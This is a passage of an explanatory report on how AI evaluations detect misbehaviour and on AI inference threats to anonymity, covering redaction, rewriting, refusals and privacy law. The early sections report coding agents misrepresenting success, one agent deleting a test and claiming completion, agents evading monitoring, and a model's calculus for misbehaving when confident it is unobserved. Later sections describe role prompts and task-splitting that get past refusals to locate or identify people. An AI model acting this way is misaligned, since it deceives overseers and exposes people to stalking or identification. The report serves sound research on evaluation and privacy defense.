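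In the table above, the copy of GPT-5.2 called 5.12% of the replays tests, slightly less than the 5.38% for real conversations. With so many transcripts in each group, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is far too small to help the model tell them apart. The copy called 100% of SWE-Bench tasks tests, so that verdict is about 19 times as likely for a SWE-Bench task as for a real conversation (100/5.38), or about 4.2 bits of evidence. For a replay, the ratio is 0.95, so the verdict gives almost no evidence.

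A model that is better at detecting evaluations might find cues that GPT-5.2 missed. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was also continuing conversations from its own deployment, so the earlier replies matched its style. A new model continuing an older model's conversation could detect that the earlier replies differ from what it would have written.

Replay can also predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 and tested the method on three earlier releases. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. Replay correctly predicted whether the content would become more or less common in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts.

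Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix.

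Agents that use tools are harder to replay because their work depends on files and services that have since changed, but another model can imitate the tools' responses. To test this on coding work by OpenAI employees, the researchers showed a model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

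Even a perfect replay can miss rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million turns, a replay of 300,000 turns has about a 3% chance of including it. Evaluators invent tests largely for this reason, since they can then put the model in a dangerous situation as often as necessary. But the model is also more likely to identify an unusual situation as a possible test.

Most outside evaluators don't have real conversations to replay, because companies usually can't share them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such estimates are useful to someone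 with no other data but too imprecise for a close decision.

Replay also poses a privacy risk. OpenAI used conversations from people who had let it use their data to improve models, and it first used software to remove identifying details. The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts show that removing names doesn't always prevent identification, so a company can't solve the access problem just by publishing redacted conversations.

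### Monitoring real use

Evaluators can avoid the secrecy problem by studying what models do in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and made serious attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. One agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set.

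Monitoring a model in real use covers situations that nobody set up, so the results can't come from the model suspecting that a task is artificial. But monitoring finds problems only after people have started to use the model, when some of the harm may already have happened. Someone also has to notice the problems. A false claim about a deleted test is easy to check in the code, but a subtly biased recommendation may leave nothing to check.

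A model can also reason about whether it is being monitored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model working where data retention is sensitive might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged. If it behaves well only when it expects someone to check, it could then misbehave where there is the least oversight. They found little sign of this so far. Manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns in one sample and 0.01% of internal coding conversations in another, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the real environment.

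OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Combining them makes sense because they fail in different ways. Replays are hard for a model to recognize but miss rare dangers, which fixed tests can cover even though they are easy to recognize.

### Giving up secrecy

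Evaluators could also stop trying to hide tests and aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's published principles for Claude already encourage this, advising the model to act as if the consequences could be real, though it may point out that it might be in a test.

Researchers can measure invariance by running the same task with different statements about its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and as peralice did. In peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.1 was fairly invariant, with a difference of 4 percentage points, while Fable 5.2 was not, with a difference of 27. Invariance makes test results more trustworthy, but an invariant model can still behave badly, and Fable 5.1 was the model that cheated in more than half of its runs.

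This comparison also cannot reveal a model that always suspects a test. If a model assumes that every task might be a test, adding a line about testing won't change its behavior, so it will seem to act the same whether or not it is being tested. It might still behave differently once it became confident that a situation was real. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, call the ability to recognize real situations deployment awareness, and consider it the more dangerous ability for a model that hides bad intentions.

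A simple calculation shows why confidence matters. Suppose such a model would gain *G* by misbehaving in real use and lose *L* by doing so in a test, and it believes with probability *p* that the situation is real. Misbehaving pays only if:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If a model would lose nine times as much by misbehaving in a test as it would gain by misbehaving in real use, it has to be more than 90% sure that it isn't being tested before misbehaving is worthwhile. A test would catch this model only if it were realistic enough to make the model that confident, which is much harder than leaving it unsure.

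Brazilek and Ornament therefore propose the reverse of realistic testing, in which developers make real use look more like a test. In the example, a model that was 95% sure a task was real would misbehave, but one that was only 80% sure would not. Developers would no longer need to disguise their tests perfectly, because the model could never be confident that a task was real.

Making real work resemble a test could backfire with a model that has no hidden intentions. Abdelnabi and Salem warn that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks nothing real is at stake. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in tests than in real use, apparently because they misread what the tests were for. An agent that mistook real work for a test might start guessing what an imaginary evaluator wanted and pay less attention to the warning in front of it.

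## Do redaction, rewriting and refusals keep information hidden?

Redaction, rewriting and refusals all help, but none is reliable. Deleting names and numbers leaves most of a text's meaning in place. Rewriting a text with a model protects people much better but removes some useful detail. Refusals stop many people who ask a model directly, but the model can usually still make the inference.

### People's own judgment

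The simplest defense is to leave out revealing details, but people are bad at recognizing them. In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short comments written by a language model. From each comment, a model could infer one of eight attributes, such as the writer's age or occupation. Participants rated how likely each attribute was to be inferable, and they recognized the right one 48% of the time. Random ratings would have given 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as recognizing it. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

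The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could not infer it. Only 28% of the participants' rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in prompts, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced the information with placeholders and 12% when it used vaguer wording. These figures exclude the 22% of comments in which Rescriber found nothing to change.

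In one comment, the writer said that after turning 30, "folks respected me driving them around more", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant replaced the driving with giving people rides, which kept the clue, while ChatGPT removed the driving. But ChatGPT failed to disguise a comment about the ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, because it removed the palace's name but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant succeeded by changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a local ghost story spot.

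Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites it worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting a detail and 67% for replacing it with something more general. These rates are higher than the success rates across all the rewrites, because the researchers tried to sample equal numbers of successes and failures, but the ranking is still informative.

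Participants knew the study was about privacy, so people in ordinary conversations probably notice even less. But they might take more care with their own secrets than with a stranger's comment.

### What redaction leaves behind

Redaction software looks for particular kinds of text, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, and masks them. Here is an invented message before and after:

| Version | Text |
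|---|---|
| Before | I'm Maria Keller, 555-0142. I'm the only vet on the island, and the ferry broke down again, so I missed my twins' first day at school. |
| After | I'm (name), (phone). I'm the only vet on the island, and the ferry broke down again, so I missed my twins' first day at school. |

The second version has no name or number, but anyone who works out which island it is can look up the vet, and the detail about the twins would confirm the match.

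Redaction software sometimes finds nothing to mask in text that still reveals where someone lived. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there at the time. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) had already argued that redaction can remove specified items but can't claim to preserve privacy, because knowing which details are private requires context.

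Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much information survives redaction. They assumed an attacker who has a redacted set of records and knows three facts about someone in it. A program finds the record that best matches those facts, and a language model checks how much of the original record the attacker could learn from it. Microsoft's commercial redaction tool removed little that mattered from patient descriptions in medical exam questions. It left 74% of the information available, compared with 85% without redaction. The program found the right record 79% of the time after redaction and 92% before.

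This test favors the attacker because the three facts came from the record itself, though in different words. The exam descriptions also probably contained few names for the tool to remove. But the tool also left 74% of the information in real ChatGPT conversations, so the result doesn't depend on the exam questions.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise so that no single person's record can change the output much. In its basic form, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any possible output:

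P(output from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(output from *D*′)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and an ε of 3 allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 20. Xin and colleagues trained a model under this rule to write substitutes for the patient descriptions. With ε at 3, the substitutes hid about 92% of the information. But a language model answered only 41% of the exam questions correctly with the substitutes, compared with 69% with the original descriptions, and did worse than the 44% it scored with no descriptions.

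### One model guesses and another rewrites

Staab and colleagues had shown earlier how well models infer attributes from Reddit comments. They then used the same ability for defense, in a method they call adversarial anonymization:

1. An attacker model reads the text and guesses the attributes that the writer wants to hide, with its reasons.
2. An editor model receives the text and the guesses, then removes or generalizes the details behind them.
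3. The attacker tries again on the new version, without seeing the old one.
4. The loop ends when the attacker can't infer any of the attributes or after a fixed number of rounds.

Given the vet's message, the attacker might first point to the job and the island. The editor could then change the text to "Travel problems kept me from work that few people here do, and I missed my children's first day at school." From this, the attacker might guess that the writer is a parent in their thirties who lives somewhere remote. After another round, the editor might reduce the message to "Travel problems made me miss a family event", which is safe but conveys very little.

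GPT-4 inferred personal attributes from the comments on 426 Reddit profiles with 86.7% accuracy, which fell to 66.3% when Microsoft's tool redacted the comments. Accuracy was 41.6% after five rounds of a loop in which an attacker guessed the attributes and an editor used those guesses to rewrite the comments. When the editor never saw the guesses, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher. The loop worked best on precise facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still infer 46% of the countries but only 1.3% of the cities.

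Fifty people also rated the results on a synthetic set of texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the loop's texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Microsoft's. The loop's score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three as privacy improved.

Some guesses are still possible after rewriting because they are based on the text's topic. When the loop removed every mention of a writer's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, the attacker still guessed that the writer was a woman. Preventing that guess would require changing what the comment is about.

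*Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) calls this loop the prevailing approach to anonymizing text. But GPT-4 was both the attacker in the loop and the final judge, so a different attacker might use clues that GPT-4 missed. A model with web search is a harder test. Li and colleagues tried several defenses on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had found identifiable. In the table, useful information means the share of pairs (a fact about the person and something they said) that a model could still recover from the edited text.

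| Defense | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini with web search | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with Presidio, another Microsoft tool | 40 of 53 | 95.6% |
| Single rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 of 53 | 96.5% |
| Single rewrite, short instructions | 18 of 53 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 12 of 53 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 7 of 53 | 76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 | 10 of 53 | 59.3% |
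| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 of 53 | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues built AURA. A model with web search first lists details that could identify a particular person, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and job. A loop then marks the risky passages, and another step rewrites only those, choosing the safest of several versions. The longer list accounts for much of the gain in privacy. With only the eight standard attributes, AURA left 9 to 14 people identifiable, depending on which model did the rewriting.

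These counts may overstate how well every method works. An earlier attack had succeeded on each of the 53 interviews, but agents' answers vary, so some of the attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without any editing.

An editor can also replace true details with false ones. Wen and Li did this to 143 of their fictional interviews with real people, changing less than 1% of the characters in the text. On average, the rate at which 12 model setups identified the right person fell from 75% to 34%. It was 62% when the researchers only masked names and similar terms. Some models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make an interview less useful for research, and they may lead an attacker to someone who had nothing to do with the interview.

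An average can also understate how exposed people remain, because a real attacker can try several models. After the masking, 85% of the people were still identified by at least one of the 12 setups.

### Hiding a writing style

Rewriting can also target an author's style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small language model read five samples of a person's writing and describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts by that person to suppress those habits.

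The researchers tested the rewrites with classifiers trained to recognize who wrote the original texts. For ten bloggers, the classifier's F1 score fell from 66 to 26 out of 100. For nine Google reviewers, it fell from 77 to 21. Random guessing would score about 10, so the rewrites still carried some information about who wrote the originals. When the attacker retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its score rose to 35.

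The blog rewrites were about as fluent as the originals. Khan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 41 for the original posts and 42 for the rewrites. Perplexity is higher when a language model predicts a text less accurately. Differential privacy at a strict setting hid the authors better, with an F1 score of 7, but raised perplexity to 8,770, which means the text was barely readable.

Khan and colleagues suspect that the classifiers also relied on content left in the rewrites. Desai and colleagues found the same weakness in paraphrasing.

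Imitating another writer isn't a dependable way to hide authorship either. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that imitations produced by prompting a model don't get past software that checks whether two texts share an author.

### Changing the clues in a photo

As Luo and colleagues' tests showed, hiding one clue in a photo may not be enough to conceal where it was taken. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed a Tiffany & Co. storefront from a picture taken in Columbus, Ohio, and the model still placed it in Columbus. When they instead added a plaque with the name of the Cuban writer José Martí, the model placed it in Coral Gables, Florida.

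Their system therefore tries removing, replacing and adding a clue, then keeps whichever version moves a model's guess the farthest. OpenAI's o3 chose the edits, and the researchers also tested the edited photos on seven other models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 32% to 9% for the city and from 13% to 3% for the street. It still named the right country 83% of the time, but this was easy because the photos came from California. Adding random visual noise instead barely affected GPT-5.

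Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, got similar results on 525 ordinary photos from around the world. Their system picks a distant place with a similar landscape and changes small local details in the photo to match that place, leaving the landscape itself unchanged. The share of photos that Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. An attacker who asked for several possible locations, or told the model to discard conflicting clues, recovered some, but not most, of the lost accuracy.

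Other methods make changes that people can hardly see. *GeoShield* (2025) adjusted individual pixels to mislead vision-language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026) found that this worked less well on everyday photos and newer models, and instead altered the compressed representation from which an image generator rebuilds the picture. Fewer than 5% of guesses by five commercial models then fell within 1 km of the true location.

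People have to apply all of these methods before posting the photo, so they can't protect copies already online. Visible edits also make the picture slightly false, which may not matter for a vacation photo but would matter for a news picture or evidence of damage to a house.

### When a model declines

AI companies also train some models to decline requests to locate or identify people, but how often they decline depends on the wording. Wang, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave a usable answer to 29% of direct requests for a photo's coordinates. It answered more often when they asked for an address and step-by-step reasoning. Both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 answered every time when the prompt gave them a role to play.

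A refusal can also reveal most of the answer. More than 94% of the refusals in that study described the location clues in the photo and left out only the final coordinates. A reader who learns which details matter, such as a tram, shop signs or a church tower, can use them to search for the place.

Models are just as inconsistent about refusing when the task is to identify a person. Lermen and colleagues got a refusal or no guess for 22 of the 33 scientists in the Interviewer transcripts, but Li and colleagues saw no refusals from the three models they used as attackers. The two studies used different prompts and models, so an attacker who meets a refusal can try another combination.

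Wen and Li explicitly told each of their 12 setups not to re-identify anyone. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning effort, named nobody in 143 interviews, while Llama 4 Maverick named someone in 139. When a model withheld the name, it still described the person in 58% of cases, often with their job, institution and field. In 37% of cases it had already found the name through web search. One model sent the search provider two queries containing the person's real name, then returned an empty answer to the user.

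A model can refuse only if it recognizes what the user is trying to do. Lermen and colleagues report that Li, in the first study of the Interviewer transcripts, got past the safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that were each harmless. Summarizing an interview, finding papers on a topic and comparing two project descriptions are ordinary research tasks. The purpose becomes visible only when someone combines the results, which can happen outside the conversation. A model that refused every such task could not help students and librarians with their normal work.

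Declining to state an inference doesn't remove it, either. A model learns to recognize places and writing styles from its training data, and training it later to decline may leave that ability intact. An unstated inference can still affect the model's answers, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. A chatbot that declines to guess a user's ethnicity might still give that user different advice based on the ethnicity it inferred.

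Text can be altered so that a model refuses to profile its writer, but the refusal hides nothing from a human reader or from a model that doesn't respond to the alterations. In *Stop Tracking Me!*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined such alterations with word-by-word anonymization, and the profiling accuracy of open models fell from about 50% to below 5%.

### Why refusals may still be worthwhile

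A safeguard can be useful even if an expert can get around it, because many people who misuse a chatbot are not experts. A jealous former partner may upload a photo, ask where it was taken and give up after a refusal. At the rate Wang, Li and colleagues measured, Opus 4.5 would refuse about 71% of such requests for coordinates. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, someone who tried up to three times would succeed 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that refuses a photo once is likely to refuse it again.

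In Wen and Li's tests, telling the models not to identify anyone lowered their average success rate from 75% to 22%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. The models also searched less, so the person's name appeared in the search results 44% of the time, down from 77%. An attacker won't add such an instruction, but a company that runs a chatbot can add it for all its users. The company can't add it for people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

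When someone works around a refusal to make a model guess withheld information, the guess is also hard to check. An official who pressures a model into naming the author of an anonymous pamphlet can't test the name the way someone who tricks a model into explaining how to build a device can test the device. The long prompt needed to get an answer may also have biased the guess. These problems could discourage a careful official, but a careless one might arrest the wrong person.

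Refusals also turn away people with good reasons to ask, such as a journalist checking where a photo was taken or a writer testing whether a draft reveals who they are. The writer loses the most direct way to find out what others could learn from the draft with a less restrictive model.

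## What can a promise of anonymity or privacy still mean?

An organization can still keep promises about its own conduct, such as deleting a chat or not telling an author who reviewed a paper. It can rarely promise that nobody will identify the people in a published text, because that depends on what others can infer. Under European law, the same text can be anonymous for one holder and personal data for another, and it can stop being anonymous as inference gets easier.

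### Five common promises

Inference makes some promises false. It leaves others literally true but defeats their purpose.

| Promise | What the organization literally promises | What inference does |
|---|---|---|
| "Your data is anonymized" | Nobody can realistically connect the data to you | Breaks the promise if someone can |
| "We do not collect your location" | The company doesn't record where your device is | Defeats the purpose if your photos reveal it |
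| Private or temporary chat | The company keeps the chat out of your history and deletes it later | Defeats the purpose if you expected the model to learn nothing about you |
| Anonymous peer review | The journal won't tell authors who you are | Defeats the purpose if an author can infer it |
| Anonymous survey | Your employer won't see who gave which answer | Can break the promise, depending on the answers |

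A journal that withholds a reviewer's name has kept its promise even if an author gets the name by pasting the review into a model. But Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the ICML reviews described earlier, so withholding the name may do little to protect the identity of a reviewer who publishes a lot.

A promise not to collect users' locations is harder to judge. A company that stores users' photos without analyzing them can truthfully say that it doesn't collect their locations. If it uses a model to infer locations from the photos and saves the results, the statement is at best misleading, because the company now has the locations.

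An anonymous survey can reveal what individuals think even without AI. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives the example of a company that tells managers only how many people chose each answer. If a whole team took part and nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that every member was critical. A box for written comments adds the risk that a model, or the manager, will identify the writer.

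### When European law treats data as personal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so organizations have a strong reason to call their data anonymous. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of removing identities as legal rather than technical.

Data is personal if it relates to someone who is identified or identifiable. Distinguishing someone from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently is enough to identify them, even without a name. In one of the European Data Protection Board's examples, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the two details together distinguish that person.

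In EU law, whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The risk doesn't have to be zero, because the EU's Court of Justice disregards a method if its chance of success is insignificant in practice. That is the case when the method is impossible, illegal, or takes disproportionate time, money and labor. Organizations also have to consider what other information someone could obtain, and both current and foreseeable technology.

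Cheaper inference therefore changes which data counts as personal. A company could once argue that hours of detective work to identify an ordinary forum user were disproportionate, but that is much harder to argue when an agent costs $1 to $4 per profile, as in Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News study. The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce both the cost of these techniques and the time needed to gather scattered public information. If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data becomes personal again and the organization is accountable for how it handles that data, so the EDPB recommends rechecking anonymized data periodically.

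A dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. If even one person is identifiable, the GDPR applies to the whole set unless the holder treats the records separately. But a correct guess doesn't count against anonymity if the guesser can't know it is correct. The EDPB gives the example of someone who estimates every employee's salary, gets one right and can't tell which. Well-calibrated confidence scores therefore matter legally as well as technically, because an attacker can use them to decide which guesses to trust.

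The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify people, partly because identification can happen by accident. Similarly, Ko and colleagues' agents linked an anonymized record to a person during an analysis that didn't call for identifying anyone.

These guidelines are a draft. The EDPB invited comments until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

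### One text, two holders

The ruling in *EDPS v SRB* concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected the comments and sent some of them to the advisory firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would share their comments with Deloitte.

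The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), held that coded data isn't always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could connect them to the people who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information. A capable model makes this second condition harder to meet, because replacing a name with a code doesn't change what the comment itself reveals.

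The Court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB could identify those people when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify them later. It found that opinions are closely linked to the person who expresses them, citing an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on an exam related to the examiner as well as the candidate. By the same reasoning, a peer review relates to its reviewer and is personal data for anyone who can realistically identify the reviewer.

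Suppose a university interviews 20 nurses about mistakes at work. It removes names from the transcripts, keeps a separate list of who said what, and posts the transcripts online.

The transcripts are clearly personal data for the university because it has the list. Deleting the list wouldn't settle whether they are still personal data, since the university could use a model to identify the nurses too.

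A stranger has no list, but may have a few dollars and a model with web search. If a nurse mentions a rare specialty and the year a ward closed, the model may find a staff page that matches those details. The transcripts are then personal data for the stranger as well. Website terms that forbid identification wouldn't change this by themselves, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. The university also can't assume that readers are unskilled. In a case about a press release, the Court considered what investigative journalists could find out, since press releases are meant for journalists.

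In the Anthropic interviews described earlier, an agent repeatedly named the same person for 43 of 1,250 transcripts, or 3.4%. If each nurse independently faced the same risk, the chance that at least one was identifiable would be:

1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 50%

That one nurse could make the whole set personal data. The real risk might be lower, because nobody confirmed the 43 matches and there may be less information online about nurses' work. But it might be higher for nurses from a single hospital.

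The transcripts might be anonymous for a research partner that could read them only on a secure system, with no web access and no way to copy them. Even then, the university would have to tell the nurses about the partner when it collected the interviews.

The law may not cover the person who does the most harm. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so a curious colleague who identifies a nurse from the transcripts and tells nobody may not be covered, but the university that published them is.

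### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organizations can't process such data unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveals these facts indirectly.

The case came from Lithuania, where people who received public funds had to declare their interests. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the published declarations included information about a spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, even though the name itself isn't sensitive. As quoted in Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data*, the Court's test is whether an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction" can reveal the sensitive fact.

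Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, considers this more a restatement of existing law than a major change, whereas Inside Privacy calls it a very broad interpretation. The test is hard to apply to language models, because a long chat history almost always lets a reader deduce something about the user's health, religion or politics. If the test covers anything that could be deduced, nearly every chat log contains sensitive data. If it covers only what a company actually deduces, the company can store very revealing logs without extra protection as long as it doesn't analyze them.

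The facts of the case favor the broader reading. Van Bael & Bellis's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that publication counted as processing sensitive data because people could deduce sexual orientation from the names. The Lithuanian authority didn't have to make the deduction itself.

### The proposed change to the definition

The EU hasn't changed its definition of personal data, and a proposal to change it has lost support. The European Commission made the proposal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital rules. Under the proposal, data would not be personal for an organization that couldn't realistically identify anyone from it, even if another organization could.

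This sounds much like *EDPS v SRB*, and the Commission said the proposal took that ruling into account. But the Commission's text also said that data would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, it would if the holder were reasonably likely to pass the data on. The difference matters for anyone who publishes text that they can't trace to a person but a reader with a better model could.

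Supporters want the law to depend on whether the particular organization holding the data can realistically identify someone, a test that Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues for. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that this change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, sided with the critics. A February 2026 draft dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council adopted its negotiating position in October. The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

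The European Parliament must also agree on a position before final negotiations can begin. Its members presented a first draft report in July, according to Tar's *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (2026). The proposal was still undecided on November 19, when a coalition of civil society groups, unions, academics and companies urged lawmakers not to weaken data protection (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

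### California law and AI companies' own rules

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of traits such as someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself or based them on public records. A company that infers a user's home city and adds it to a profile therefore can't avoid the law by saying that the user never provided it.

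The law applies only to businesses, mostly large ones, so it doesn't help when a stranger identifies someone. It covers inferences used to create a profile, so it is unclear whether it covers a guess that a chatbot makes while answering a question and never records.

AI companies' promises tend to cover what they store and how they use it later. In 2025 OpenAI kept ChatGPT's temporary chats out of the user's history, the assistant's memory and model training, but could retain a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Google kept temporary chats with Gemini for up to 72 hours. These rules limit how much evidence builds up across conversations, but they don't prevent the model from inferring the user's age or job during a chat and adapting its answers.

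OpenAI's US privacy policy of November 2024 went further and said that the company didn't process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about consumers. The wording closely follows California's law, which lets people limit some uses of their sensitive data unless the business collects it without the purpose of inferring characteristics. Because the promise is about purpose, if a model uses a mention of diabetes to suggest a recipe, it has made an inference about the user, but the company can say that its purpose was to answer the question.

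The same policy listed uploaded images as user content, separately from location information. A company with such a policy can hold a photo that shows where someone lives without classifying it as location data. Stored memories raise a similar question, since many of those in Dash's study went beyond plain facts about the user. Companies revise their policies often, so anyone relying on one of these promises should check the current version.

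### What k-anonymity and differential privacy promise

Some promises of anonymity have a mathematical definition. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying facts in it, such as ZIP code, sex and birth year, belongs to at least *k* people. With *k* = 5, someone who knows these facts about a neighbor finds at least five matching records. But if all those records show the same diagnosis, that person learns the neighbor's diagnosis. The EDPB describes the same weakness in tables that group diagnoses by sex, birth year and shortened postcode.

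This method works only if the publisher knows which facts could identify someone, which is rarely possible with free text. Suppose 125 interviews each reveal 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population. Those facts can combine in about 1 million (2²⁰) ways, so the chance that any of the other 124 people matches a given person is about 124 in 1 million. To give every interview four matches, an editor would have to remove nearly all the detail that makes the interviews worth reading.

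Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the published result, but others can still infer things about that person. If a survey shows that nearly all sailors in a town smoke, people will guess that a particular sailor smokes, even if he never took part.

The EDPB makes a similar distinction. A guess that Connor likes green is personal data, but the general statement someone could base it on, "Green is a popular colour", is not. When it isn't clear how someone reached an inference, the EDPB suggests producing the published data with and without the person's record. If the inference works equally well both times, it doesn't depend on that person's data. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

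The guarantee weakens with repeated use, because the ε values of separate releases add up. One release with ε = 1 lets the probability of a result differ by a factor of at most 2.7, but ten such releases allow a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

A useful setting is hard to find for free text. In Li and colleagues' tests, the strict setting left no useful information, and the looser one (ε = 140) still left some people identifiable. Taken at face value, ε = 140 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁶¹, which guarantees almost nothing. It can also be unclear whose record a text is. If a nurse describes a colleague's mistake, leaving out the colleague's own interview doesn't remove the nurse's account of it.

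### Publish less, control use, or expect less?

Publishing less text is the most reliable protection, because nobody can withdraw a text once others have copied it. Redaction that protects an interview from today's models may fail against those of 2030. Lermen and colleagues point out that, for anonymized tables, the only effective defense was generally not to release them, and suggest reconsidering the release of text in the same way. They also acknowledge a drawback, since this text is what makes online communities valuable. The argument is strongest for organizations that publish other people's words. A university can often let researchers apply for access to interviews, but a support forum can't help people unless they can read it.

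Others would rather limit how data is used than how much of it exists. Since nearly any message or photo can reveal something, strict limits on collection would make ordinary communication impossible. Much of the harm comes when someone acts on the information, such as an employer who rejects an applicant or a stalker who visits an address, and the law can prohibit those acts however the person obtained it. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, in which inferred race affected decisions, support this view.

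Controls on use work best when regulators know who holds the data. The EU is trying such controls with the Google search records that competitors will receive. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the EDPB accepted anonymization backed by contracts, although it called the click data highly unique. In the EDPB's letter to the Commission, Talus (2026) cautions that the approach might not be sufficient in other circumstances. The approach depends on supervising a small number of known recipients, and nobody can supervise everyone who downloads an open-weight model and a set of published interviews.

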